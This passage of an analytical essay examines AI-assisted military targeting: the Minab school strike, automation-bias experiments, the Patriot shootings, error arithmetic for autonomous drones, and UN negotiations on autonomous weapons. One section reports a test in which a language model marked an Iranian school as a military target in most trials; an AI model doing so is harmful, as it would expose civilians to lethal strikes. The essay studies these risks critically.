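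UN investigators reached a harsher conclusion without relying on AI's role. In The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, Reuters reports that they believe the United States acted on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site, failed to verify it adequately, and was aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, they also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The duty to verify applied to the building itself, whatever Maven recommended.

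A later test suggests how language models might handle such a site. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, gave several models public satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025 in which a wall separated the school from the compound. It asked them to mark military targets with coordinates or boxes, sometimes with a limit of three. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school more often than any other model, in 69% of trials when the testers called the images real and 72% when they called them a video game, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). Anthropic called the results unacceptable.

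This is not evidence about the February strike, because Vals did not reproduce Maven or its data, and Reuters reported the release of Opus 5.5 in September, so that model cannot have been used. The scoring rule may also inflate the result, since a large box around the whole compound would presumably count if it covered the school. Still, an officer who asks such a model for targets near a military compound should foresee that it may include neighbouring buildings.

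### How much an approval adds

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 900 are valid and 100 are not. Three reviewers go through the same list:

| Reviewer | Valid targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: approves 95% of valid and 20% of wrong targets | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Hurried: approves 99% of valid and 90% of wrong targets | 891 | 90 | 9.2% |
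| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 10% |

All three commanders can truthfully sign that a human approved every strike. The commander who relies on the careful reviewer can expect about one in 44 approved targets to be wrong. For the one who relies on the hurried reviewer, it is about one in 11, barely better than the raw list. A review's value depends on how much more often the reviewer approves valid targets than wrong ones. If the reviewer approves both at the same rate, approval is no evidence that a target is valid, however sincere the review.

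A check can also fail because it tests for the wrong thing. Reviewers of Lavender's recommendations reportedly checked whether the person was male. That would catch a woman mistaken for a militant, perhaps because she was using his phone, but it would pass every male teacher, cousin or neighbour the system had wrongly recommended. If nearly all the people wrongly recommended were men, the check would barely reduce the error rate.

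Armies can test how well operators catch a machine's errors. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of guns or knives into X-ray images and records whether the screener stops the bag. Engineers could mix invalid targets into the truck detector's list, without letting any of them reach a weapon, and count how many the operators approve. Without this figure, a commander can foresee that someone will look at the screen, but not how likely that person is to reject an invalid target.

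Time limits what any reviewer can catch. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. American practice before the war was also fast. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 20 people in an army unit using Maven could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The unit aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision if they shared the work equally. In 2025 the British army tried a prototype called ASGARD, which, according to Human Rights Watch, was presented as a way to shorten the targeting process from hours or days to minutes.

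The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds on average. The time spent checking each target may have been far longer, since planners can prepare fixed targets for months and many teams can work at once. But Bloomberg's sources said the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise the list.

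Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who chooses a method that leaves little time for verification cannot then use lack of time as an excuse. That excuse has some merit when a missile launcher is about to fire, but much less when the attacker chose the date of the campaign and, on its opening day, strikes a building that will still be there next week.

Reviewers also need information that the screen may not show. As the earlier road figures showed, half of a good detector's marks can be wrong if military trucks are rare. An operator who knows this will look harder at each mark, but the score doesn't reveal it. Human Rights Watch points out that users may be unable to see how a system works for reasons unrelated to neural networks, such as secrecy, missing documents or not knowing what data an output is based on. At Minab, the most useful missing information would have been the date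 when someone last confirmed what the building was.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can make people miss things that a machine fails to point out, and it can make them act on a machine's mistakes. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that announced most events. The aid failed to announce a few events that the gauges plainly showed. Students without the aid noticed 97% of these events, while students with it noticed 59%. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about two thirds of cases, although the gauges visibly contradicted it and the students knew the gauges were reliable.

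The students took the aid's silence to mean that all was well. The staff who, according to Bloomberg, expected Maven to flag stale intelligence seem to have read its silence the same way. But students in a laboratory have little at stake, and experts might do better.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong.

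| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced doctors got fewer than half of the X-rays right when the suggestion was wrong. They were working at their own pace on the kind of image they read every day. An operator who has been looking at drone video for six months is probably closer to the group in the top row.

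*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which more than 500 people briefly saw pictures that marked people as enemies or civilians. They then had to decide from memory whether a given person was an enemy and whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and when it disagreed, they changed their minds in about two thirds of cases. They were right about 70% of the time before hearing from the robot and about half the time afterwards. The participants had reason to doubt themselves because they saw the pictures only briefly, and a real analyst could replay the video, but the advice they trusted over their own judgment was random.

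Training might reduce automation bias, but perhaps not steadily. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the pattern may be different for soldiers. If it holds for them, a one-day course on a new targeting system could leave its users more trusting than before.

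### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented military case is the Patriot, an American air-defence system whose older software followed written rules. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, its missiles destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April they destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The British inquiry into the shooting down of the Tornado found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its rules for recognising such missiles covered many types from around the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery lacked much of its communications equipment, so its crew could not see the wider air picture available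 to other units. They had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path became clearer.

People operated every control in the Patriot crew and had the authority to refuse, but they had almost no information to justify a refusal. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general and hardly covered false alarms. A US Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2005 that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had taught operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while some 60 Patriot units were deployed, which gave the units millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. A mistake that almost never happened on a test range was therefore likely to happen somewhere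 during the war. An army that runs a target list through a million checks is likewise likely to make mistakes that almost never occurred in testing.

Engineers could read the Patriot's rules, so opacity does not explain these deaths. The people who approved the launches did not know how broadly the rules were written. With a learned system, nobody could have read the rules and explained them, though testers could have measured how often the system confused aircraft with missiles.

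### When a model also counts the civilians

A commander who approves a strike usually accepts two claims, that the target is military and that the expected harm is acceptable. Software may supply both. The simplest estimate of that harm multiplies the number of people near the target, which is the harder number to determine, by the share the blast would probably kill.

The officers who spoke to +972 said the army used an automatic method to estimate how many people were in a house in Gaza. The army took the number who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If half had left, a house with ten residents was counted as having five. The officers said nobody watched the house to check, to save time.

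Now suppose that families leave or stay together, so each house holds either ten people or none. Across 100 such houses, the method predicts 500 people and about 500 will be there, so its estimates can be right on average while being wrong about every house. If the rules permit strikes with up to seven expected civilian deaths, a commander who takes five as the maximum number present will approve all 100 strikes, and about 50 of the houses will have ten people inside. Five is arguably the correct expectation for each house, given what the commander knows, so the strikes may satisfy proportionality. But the commander must also take feasible precautions, which may include watching each house for an hour if that could distinguish the full houses from the empty ones.

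The estimate may also be wrong for a whole district at once. If the share of residents who left is calculated from mobile phone signals, a power cut that leaves phones uncharged will look like an evacuation, and every house will seem emptier than it is. Human Rights Watch has documented four Israeli digital tools in Gaza that, in its view, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Mistakes in identification carry over into the estimate of civilian harm. If a database lists a school as a barracks, an analyst or a model will count the people inside as soldiers, and the expected harm to civilians may come out near zero. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake, because the arithmetic is correct.

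Dorsey worries mainly about what commanders do with such numbers. She describes software as the latest step in a longer trend towards quantifying war, which includes methods for estimating casualties and limits on how many civilian deaths a strike may be expected to cause. According to +972's sources, the Israeli army at one stage allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant whom Lavender had marked. A fixed limit does not account for the military advantage, which changes from day to day. Numbers can still be useful. A commander given an honest estimate of "between zero and ten, and nobody has looked" would know to look, but one given "five" may think the matter is settled.

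### The case for the tools

People made terrible targeting mistakes long before armies had such software. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in October 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The other killed ten civilians, including seven children, in August 2021. Before the 2021 strike, analysts in Kabul had followed a white car for hours and interpreted each stop as part of a bomb plot. The Air Force's inspector general later found that the drone's video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch. A program that marked every child on the screen might have alerted the crew in time to stop the strike.

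Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, proposed tools of this kind in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). Software could warn a crew that civilians had entered the target area, compare the scene with the one planners had used for their estimate, or recognise protective symbols such as the red cross. Despite her criticism, Dorsey cites their report and accepts that decision-support systems can sometimes help prevent violations of the law.

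Minab fits this argument rather well. The new walls and the playground were visible in satellite images, and an analyst's note existed in another system. Comparing ten years of pictures of thousands of sites is dull, slow work for people, and software could send a person the few dozen sites that had changed. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Centcom has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

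Such tools would let a commander foresee more, but their benefit depends on how the army uses the time they save. If an army wrongly strikes five of every 100 targets by the old method and two of every 100 by the new one, civilians are safer as long as the number of strikes stays the same. If the faster method leads it to strike 1,000 targets instead of 100, the wrong strikes rise from five to 20. Some of the extra strikes may shorten the war or replace less accurate attacks, so this rise doesn't prove that the new method is worse for civilians. But the lower error rate alone doesn't show that fewer civilians will die. Semafor similarly raises the prospect of deadly errors at scale.

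A warning tool also brings back the problem of how crews interpret the absence of a warning. Once they are used to a program that marks children, they may assume an unmarked courtyard is empty. It is probably safest to let the tool stop a strike but never clear one. That rule is easy to write into a manual, but the experiments with the flight aid suggest that people will find it hard to follow.

### What would count as verification

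Article 57 does not oblige a commander to inspect every picture personally. Staff can do the checking, and no army could work otherwise. But the person who decides must have good grounds for believing that they did it properly. A signature on a list cannot provide these grounds. A commander who relies on a recommendation system should know at least:

- how many of its recommendations turned out to be right in conditions like today's;
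- which sources it draws on, and when somebody last confirmed the entry for this target;
- which checks its users think it makes but it does not;
- how often reviewers reject wrong targets that testers have planted in the list.

The third item is easy to forget, and it may have been decisive at Minab. A contract could require the supplier to state it in one page.

The check on the particular target then has to use information that the software did not. For a fixed building, it is nearly always feasible to check a recent picture, a list of protected sites and an ordinary map. The officers' reasons should not all come from the same record. "The system recommends it" and "the database lists it as a Guard facility" count as one reason if the system took its information from the database.

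Reviewers cannot defer to a detector's verdict if they judge the target before they see that verdict. They can't do this for all the footage of a road, because the detector is meant to save them from watching it. But the army could show its operators a mix of vehicles that the detector did and didn't mark, with its boxes removed, and ask which ones are army trucks. If they disagree with the detector on roughly the vehicles it got wrong, their approval is a useful check.

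Operators can check a marked lorry without knowing why the detector marked it, but checking takes time, which limits how many recommendations a staff can properly approve. If each check takes ten minutes, six operators can verify 36 lorries an hour. If the detector marks 200 in that hour, the commander can add operators, raise the detector's threshold or leave 164 lorries alone. Approving the rest unchecked would amount to using an autonomous weapon with a person pressing the button, and the commander would have to foresee its effects as those of an autonomous weapon.

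In a June 2026 briefing for UN talks in Geneva, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system, including language models, "as the basis for targeting decisions". It wants the moratorium to last until states ensure, among other things, that the data are reliable, that users can cope with the speed and scale of operations, and that systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also wants states to disclose the role AI plays in their use of force.

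The case for a pause is strongest where the evidence is worst, as with software that marks people as militants and whose users can seldom discover its errors. It is weaker for a detector that an army has tested on the road in question and whose marks operators check against another source. Requiring every system to be explainable would rule out that detector too, even if it wrongly marked fewer civilians than the analysts it assists. A moratorium would not have corrected the database entry for the school, because the entry was older than the software. The effect of a moratorium also depends on how the word "basis" is read. If it covers only programs that propose targets, an army could keep the ones that compare satellite pictures and look for playgrounds.

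## When is an autonomous weapon predictable enough to use?

An autonomous weapon is predictable enough to use when the commander can say before launch what it might strike, roughly how often it would strike the wrong thing, and what would stop it if conditions changed. The commander does not have to know which vehicle it will hit, and nobody can know that when the commander decides to attack, because the weapon has not yet found a target.

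Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition with the truck detector at noon, and at 12:40 it dives at a truck. At noon the truck may have been in a farmyard ten kilometres away, and the farmer may not yet have decided to go out. Even a careful commander would have had no picture of the truck to examine before launch.

In a statement that the Associated Press reported and WFTV published, the ICRC contrasted autonomous weapons, which can be unpredictable, with a bullet, which has a distinct path. A person who fires a bullet has chosen the target, even if the shot misses. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon chooses only the conditions in which it will select a target: a stretch of road, a length of time, a type of target and a number of strikes. These choices can restore much of the foresight that the commander loses because the detector is opaque.

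### Counting the vehicles at risk

Suppose the commander sends a drone that carries several small missiles and fires at any vehicle its detector marks. About 40 civilian vehicles use the road each hour, and the drone has a 1% chance of wrongly striking each one, independently of the others. That is a cautious figure for a detector that marked none of 300 civilian vehicles in its tests, because such a result cannot rule out a rate of 1%. "Wrongful strike" here means any strike on a civilian vehicle, whether or not the commander broke the law. If n civilian vehicles pass during the flight and p is the chance of a wrongful strike on each, then

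expected wrongful strikes = n × p

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In two hours, 80 civilian vehicles pass. The expected number of wrongful strikes is 80 × 0.01 = 0.8, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. In 15 minutes, ten pass, which gives 0.1 expected wrongful strikes and about a 10% chance of at least one. The commander should therefore expect that the drone is more likely than not to hit a civilian vehicle in two hours but unlikely to hit one in 15 minutes, even though nothing new is known about the detector, which may still be responding to canvas covers.

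Other limits also affect n or p. Using the weapon in a smaller or quieter area reduces n, and choosing a target type that looks less like civilian vehicles reduces p.

| Limits on the flight | Civilian vehicles that pass | Expected wrongful strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours, main road | 80 | 0.8 | 55% |
| One hour, main road | 40 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 15 minutes, main road | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
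| Two hours, side road with four civilian vehicles an hour | 8 | 0.08 | 8% |
| Two hours, main road, tanks only (p = 0.01%) | 80 | 0.008 | 0.8% |

The figure for tanks is an assumption. Few civilian vehicles look like a tank, so a much lower rate is plausible. But testers would have to run the system on about 30,000 civilian vehicles, without it wrongly marking any of them, to show that the rate is as low as 0.01%.

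A commander can also work backwards from an acceptable risk. To keep the chance of a wrongful strike at or below 5%, at an error rate of 1%, the drone may meet no more than five civilian vehicles, which on this road takes seven and a half minutes. If the detector has made no mistakes in tests on 3,000 civilian vehicles, the cautious rate falls to 0.1%, and the drone may meet 51 vehicles, or fly for about 77 minutes. Ten times as much testing allows about ten times as much flying time. The 5% is only an example, and even a low-risk flight can be unlawful if the commander had a practicable way to attack the same trucks with less risk to civilians.

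### Choosing the right 15 minutes

A shorter flight also destroys fewer military trucks. Suppose ten use the road each hour and the detector finds 97% of them. With enough missiles, the drone would on average destroy about 19 trucks and 0.8 civilian vehicles in two hours, or about 2.4 trucks and 0.1 civilian vehicles in 15 minutes. Either way, it destroys about 24 trucks for each civilian vehicle. If the commander picks the 15 minutes at random, the time limit makes a wrongful strike less likely but doesn't improve the balance between military advantage and civilian harm.

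Knowing something about the traffic does improve the balance. If scouts report that a convoy of ten trucks will pass between 12:00 and 12:15, the commander can expect the drone to destroy almost ten trucks and 0.1 civilian vehicles, or about 97 trucks for each civilian vehicle. A limit on the weapon is most useful when it is based on information that the commander has and the detector lacks.

The same is true of the people in the vehicles. Suppose that 79 of the 80 civilian vehicles are cars with two people in each and the other is a bus with 40. If everyone in a wrongly struck vehicle dies, the expected death toll of a two-hour flight is about two, and the bus accounts for a fifth of it. The commander can avoid that fifth by checking the timetable and scheduling the flight for when the bus is not there. Short flights also leave less time for the information to go out of date. For example,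 the school beside the road may be empty at noon and letting its pupils out at two.

### Limiting the number of strikes

A loitering munition with one warhead destroys itself in its first strike, so it can hit at most one civilian vehicle. The chance that it does depends heavily on the military traffic, because a munition that strikes a military truck early cannot hit a civilian vehicle later. The table uses the same 40 civilian vehicles an hour and 1% rate, and assumes that vehicles arrive at random and that the munition dives at the first one it marks.

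| Military trucks an hour | Chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, two-hour flight | Same, 15-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 27% | 8% |
| None | 55% | 10% |

If the army has left the road, any strike the munition makes is wrongful. The commander therefore needs recent evidence that military trucks are using the road, and the time limit is a safeguard in case that evidence is out of date. When there are plenty of military trucks, the time limit makes almost no difference to the risk of a wrongful strike, but when there are none it cuts that risk from 55% to 10%.

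### When mistakes come together

These sums assume that one mistake by the drone doesn't make another more likely. But copies of a learned model tend to repeat the same mistake, and a single model may make many mistakes in a row because of something in the scene. If haze makes the detector less accurate, the average chance of a wrongful strike may still be 1% for each vehicle, but all the mistakes may happen on hazy days.

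| How the mistakes are spread | Chance of at least one, two hours | Chance of at least one, 15 minutes | Average number in a two-hour flight that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1% for each vehicle | 55% | 10% | 1.4 |
| 10% for each vehicle on one day in ten, otherwise none | 10% | 7% | 8 |
| Every vehicle on one day in 100, otherwise none | 1% | 1% | 80 |

Every row averages 0.8 wrongful strikes per two-hour flight. When mistakes cluster, fewer flights have a wrongful strike, but those that do have many more. A time limit then hardly changes the chance of a wrongful strike, though it still limits the number. In the last row, a 15-minute flight goes wrong as often as a two-hour one but wrongly hits ten vehicles instead of 80.

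A pause after the first strike is a better safeguard here. If the drone has to wait for a person to look at the result, the commander would usually avoid seven of the eight wrongful strikes in the middle row and 79 of the 80 in the last. If the mistakes were independent, the pause would prevent few of them.

When mistakes are shared, learning their cause is also worthwhile. If engineers find that haze misleads the detector, the commander can avoid most of the risk by not launching in haze. Engineers can learn this by comparing the detector's results on clear and hazy days, without having to explain each mark.

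Limits must cover the whole operation, not just each weapon. Eight drones that each patrol an equally busy stretch for 15 minutes meet 80 civilian vehicles between them, the same number that one drone meets in two hours. If 500 drones each fly a 15-minute patrol like this on the same day, the expected number of wrongful strikes is 50, even though every commander could truthfully describe a low risk. If the same haze covers the whole front, all 500 drones may make errors at the same time.

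The limits also have to work. A drone that navigates by satellite may leave its area if the enemy jams the signal, so it needs a second way to determine its position, or a rule that it stops attacking when it can't. The software must not be able to change the limits during the mission.

### What the ICRC and the 2023 declaration propose

The ICRC wants states to turn this kind of restraint into new law. In 2021 it proposed banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people, and limiting the rest. According to extracts on the website AI for Less Suffering, the limits would cover the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, the situations of use, and how people and machines interact. In the arithmetic above, duration, area and scale determine how many civilian vehicles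 the weapon meets, while target type and situation largely determine the error rate.

Which weapons pass depends on how strictly one reads "explain". If an officer only has to say after a flight that the drone hit a lorry because the lorry scored above 0.9, any such weapon would pass. If the officer has to say why the lorry scored above 0.9, hardly any neural network would. The wording favours the first reading because it refers to the weapon's effects and not to its calculations, but states that wanted to ban black-box weapons altogether could argue for the second. "Sufficiently" leaves open how good the prediction must be.

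In its August 2026 *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for a rule that would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A tank's status does not change as easily as that of a civilian bus, which may carry soldiers for a while but go back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes.

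The rule would help more with changes of status than with mistaken identity. An army truck is also military by nature, but the detector still confuses it with timber lorries. Restricting the drone to army trucks would therefore help a commander only with changes of status, while restricting it to tanks would also reduce mistaken identity.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Attackers must spare fighters who are wounded or surrendering, but these fighters look much like others. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. Its proposed text would therefore prohibit weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger.

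The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is a set of voluntary commitments endorsed by more than 50 states. It covers all military AI, including software that only recommends targets. The states undertake to give each system explicit, well-defined uses, test it within those uses throughout its life, and train people to understand its limits. They also undertake to keep its data sources and design open to audit by their own defence staff, and to be able to switch it off if it behaves unexpectedly. The declaration does not ban unpredictable weapons or require anyone to explain a model's output. The commitment to well-defined uses partly serves the same purpose as limits on area and time, because it discourages an army from using the detector on a road unlike those in its tests.

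### "Anticipated and limited"

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026 to work on a draft, which its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

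The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December 2025, would prohibit armies from using autonomous weapons in circumstances where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). A drone with a measured error rate could fail this test if it has no limit on time or area, because its effects might not be limited. Restricting a drone to 15 minutes of flight might not be enough either if it flies in haze that nobody has tested it in, since its effects might not be anticipated. Because the rule depends on the circumstances of use, the same drone could be lawful on one road and unlawful on another.

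The words "as required by IHL" make the rule somewhat circular, because it forbids only what the law already forbids. Still, the draft would have made foresight an express condition of use, whereas article 51(4) refers to effects that an attacker cannot limit and does not mention anticipating them.

The December draft also listed measures that states should take. The most important ones for a learning weapon were to:

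- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects;
- ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or neutralise itself;
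- review later changes that significantly affect how it selects targets.

Commanders could take the first measure even with an opaque detector. The draft also required states to ensure, through tests and training, that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, but it did not require anyone to be able to explain why the weapon selected a particular vehicle. The draft does not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" or "traceable". In den Bosch explained his changes to observers at an online meeting in January 2026. Ray Acheson's account for the campaign group Reaching Critical Will is titled *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026), which summarises the reaction.

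### The September 2026 report

The chair circulated a new draft on 7 July, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The ICRC noted that paragraph 32 contained the ban on effects that commanders cannot anticipate and limit, and that paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It urged states to keep both provisions, which it regarded as a practical version of the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

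The makers of the truck detector would have found some of the four requirements much harder to meet than others. They could show predictability and reliability by testing the detector enough on the road in question. They could make it traceable by keeping records of the software version, the images and the settings. Explainability would be the hardest, because the detector is a neural network. A government that wanted to use such networks therefore had an understandable reason to object to "explainable", but a much weaker one to object to "traceable".

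The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. States discussed the result the following week at a preparatory meeting, and the UN published an automatic transcript titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted that the references to predictability, reliability and traceability were gone, and that the final version did not recognise the ban on weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate or limit. Cuba said explainability had been lost too. Mexico wanted better guarantees of predictability.

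Brazil also exaggerated when it claimed that every earlier version had included the missing words. The July draft had them, but the December draft did not. Because any member can block a consensus, the deletions show only that at least one state would not accept the words, not that most states opposed them.

Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the fullest account of what remained. States should operate the weapons under responsible human command and control, and appropriately limit the scale of the operation, the types of target, the duration and the area. As far as possible, people should be able to stop or neutralise the weapon. States should also take measures against bias in data and models and against automation bias, and responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the risk-reduction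 measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances.

| Version | Separate ban on effects that commanders cannot anticipate and limit | Predictability, reliability and traceability |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Yes | Not mentioned |
| July 2026 | Yes | Required, with explainability |
| Adopted on 4 September 2026 | Missing, according to Brazil and the ICRC | Missing, according to Brazil and Cuba |

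The practical advice for the commander on the road is much the same as in December, because the limits on targets, time and area remain. The main loss is the explicit prohibition for cases where no limit makes the effects foreseeable. Existing law still prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Panama insisted that nobody may interpret the report in a way that conflicts with that law.

France named other gaps, including legal reviews of modified systems, the technical features of tests, and restrictions on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The last gap matters a great deal for weapons that learn, because the exposure calculation for a 15-minute flight is useless if the drone can extend its own flight to two hours.

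### Which weapons count

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases in which the people who plan or carry out an attack determine the specific target and the time. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, In den Bosch put on record before the adoption that the group understood a related phrase, "specific group of targets", to mean targets that people have picked out, such as a particular formation. If people choose only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous.

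So a drone that may attack the six trucks an officer has seen parked at a ford would fall outside the description, while one that may attack any military truck on the road would fall within it. The line is sensible because the officer who picked out the six trucks could check them before launch. In den Bosch also said that the test is what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for, so a manufacturer could not avoid the description by advertising an autonomous drone as a reconnaissance aircraft.

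### What Turkey, Russia and Britain said

Turkey agreed to join the consensus subject to conditions that it placed on record. Where the report says that states "must" do something, Turkey understands this to repeat existing obligations, which bind each state only as far as it has accepted them. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I. In its view, references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. It also stated that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. On that reading, other governments would have little chance of checking a claim that a drone is predictable unless the state that made the drone published its tests.

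Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It thinks humanitarian law already applies fully, autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and each state should decide how to exercise human control. In its statement, Britain welcomed the report as a significant milestone and wanted the next mandate to preserve the consensus, but did not mention the deleted passages. The United States said two subjects needed more time: how existing rules apply to these weapons and when states should review a modified system.

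### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. It endorsed the September report and gave the expert group two more years. The group must now produce the instrument, not just its elements, and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the member states in 2028.

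Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The states had started far apart, as the proposals that Nihon Jiji Shimbun compared show:

| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
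| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Adopted decision | A document whose legal nature stays open | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to the Turkish news site Anews. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. The conference could not even agree on its own agenda or rules. By contrast, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee decides by majority. On 29 October it had called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and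 Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

### Should the rules be binding?

Supporters of a treaty argue that it would set common standards. Austria warned that without one, states would develop many different national interpretations, which could undermine the law. For example, two armies might fly the same drone over the same road, one for 15 minutes and the other for two hours, and both claim to have anticipated the effects. New Zealand thinks that common obligations would also strengthen compliance with humanitarian law. Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

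Supporters also argue that time is short because armies are already using these weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) gives Ukraine as an example. The Convention's members have acted early before, banning blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them. By May 2026, 111 states had joined that protocol. But blinding lasers are a narrow category that armies could give up fairly easily, while engineers can add autonomy to almost any drone.

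The United States argued against a treaty in a paper of 4 November. It said that states can revise a non-binding document as technology and tactics change, and can apply it at once without ratification. It also said that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the risk to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal restrictions. The argument about revision has some force. A treaty that fixed test methods in 2028 might be out of date by 2030, though it could leave such details to an annex that is easier to change. The argument about civilians supports allowing well-tested weapons, but not unpredictable ones.

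Singapore's objection is harder to answer. Singapore considers a binding instrument ideal, but doubts that one would be effective if the states that build and operate these weapons stayed out. A protocol binds only the states that join it, and the United States and Russia both oppose binding rules. A treaty without them might still affect them indirectly, for instance if their allies refused to buy or host weapons that violated it, but negotiators cannot promise this.

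The content of the rules may matter as much as their legal status. None of the drafts specifies a maximum error rate or a minimum number of tests. A binding protocol that required only "predictable" effects would leave each state to decide whether a 10% chance of hitting a farmer's lorry is predictable enough. Limits on time, area and number of strikes are easier to check, because an inspector can find a drone's maximum flight time in its settings without understanding its neural network.

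## What can a review after the attack establish?

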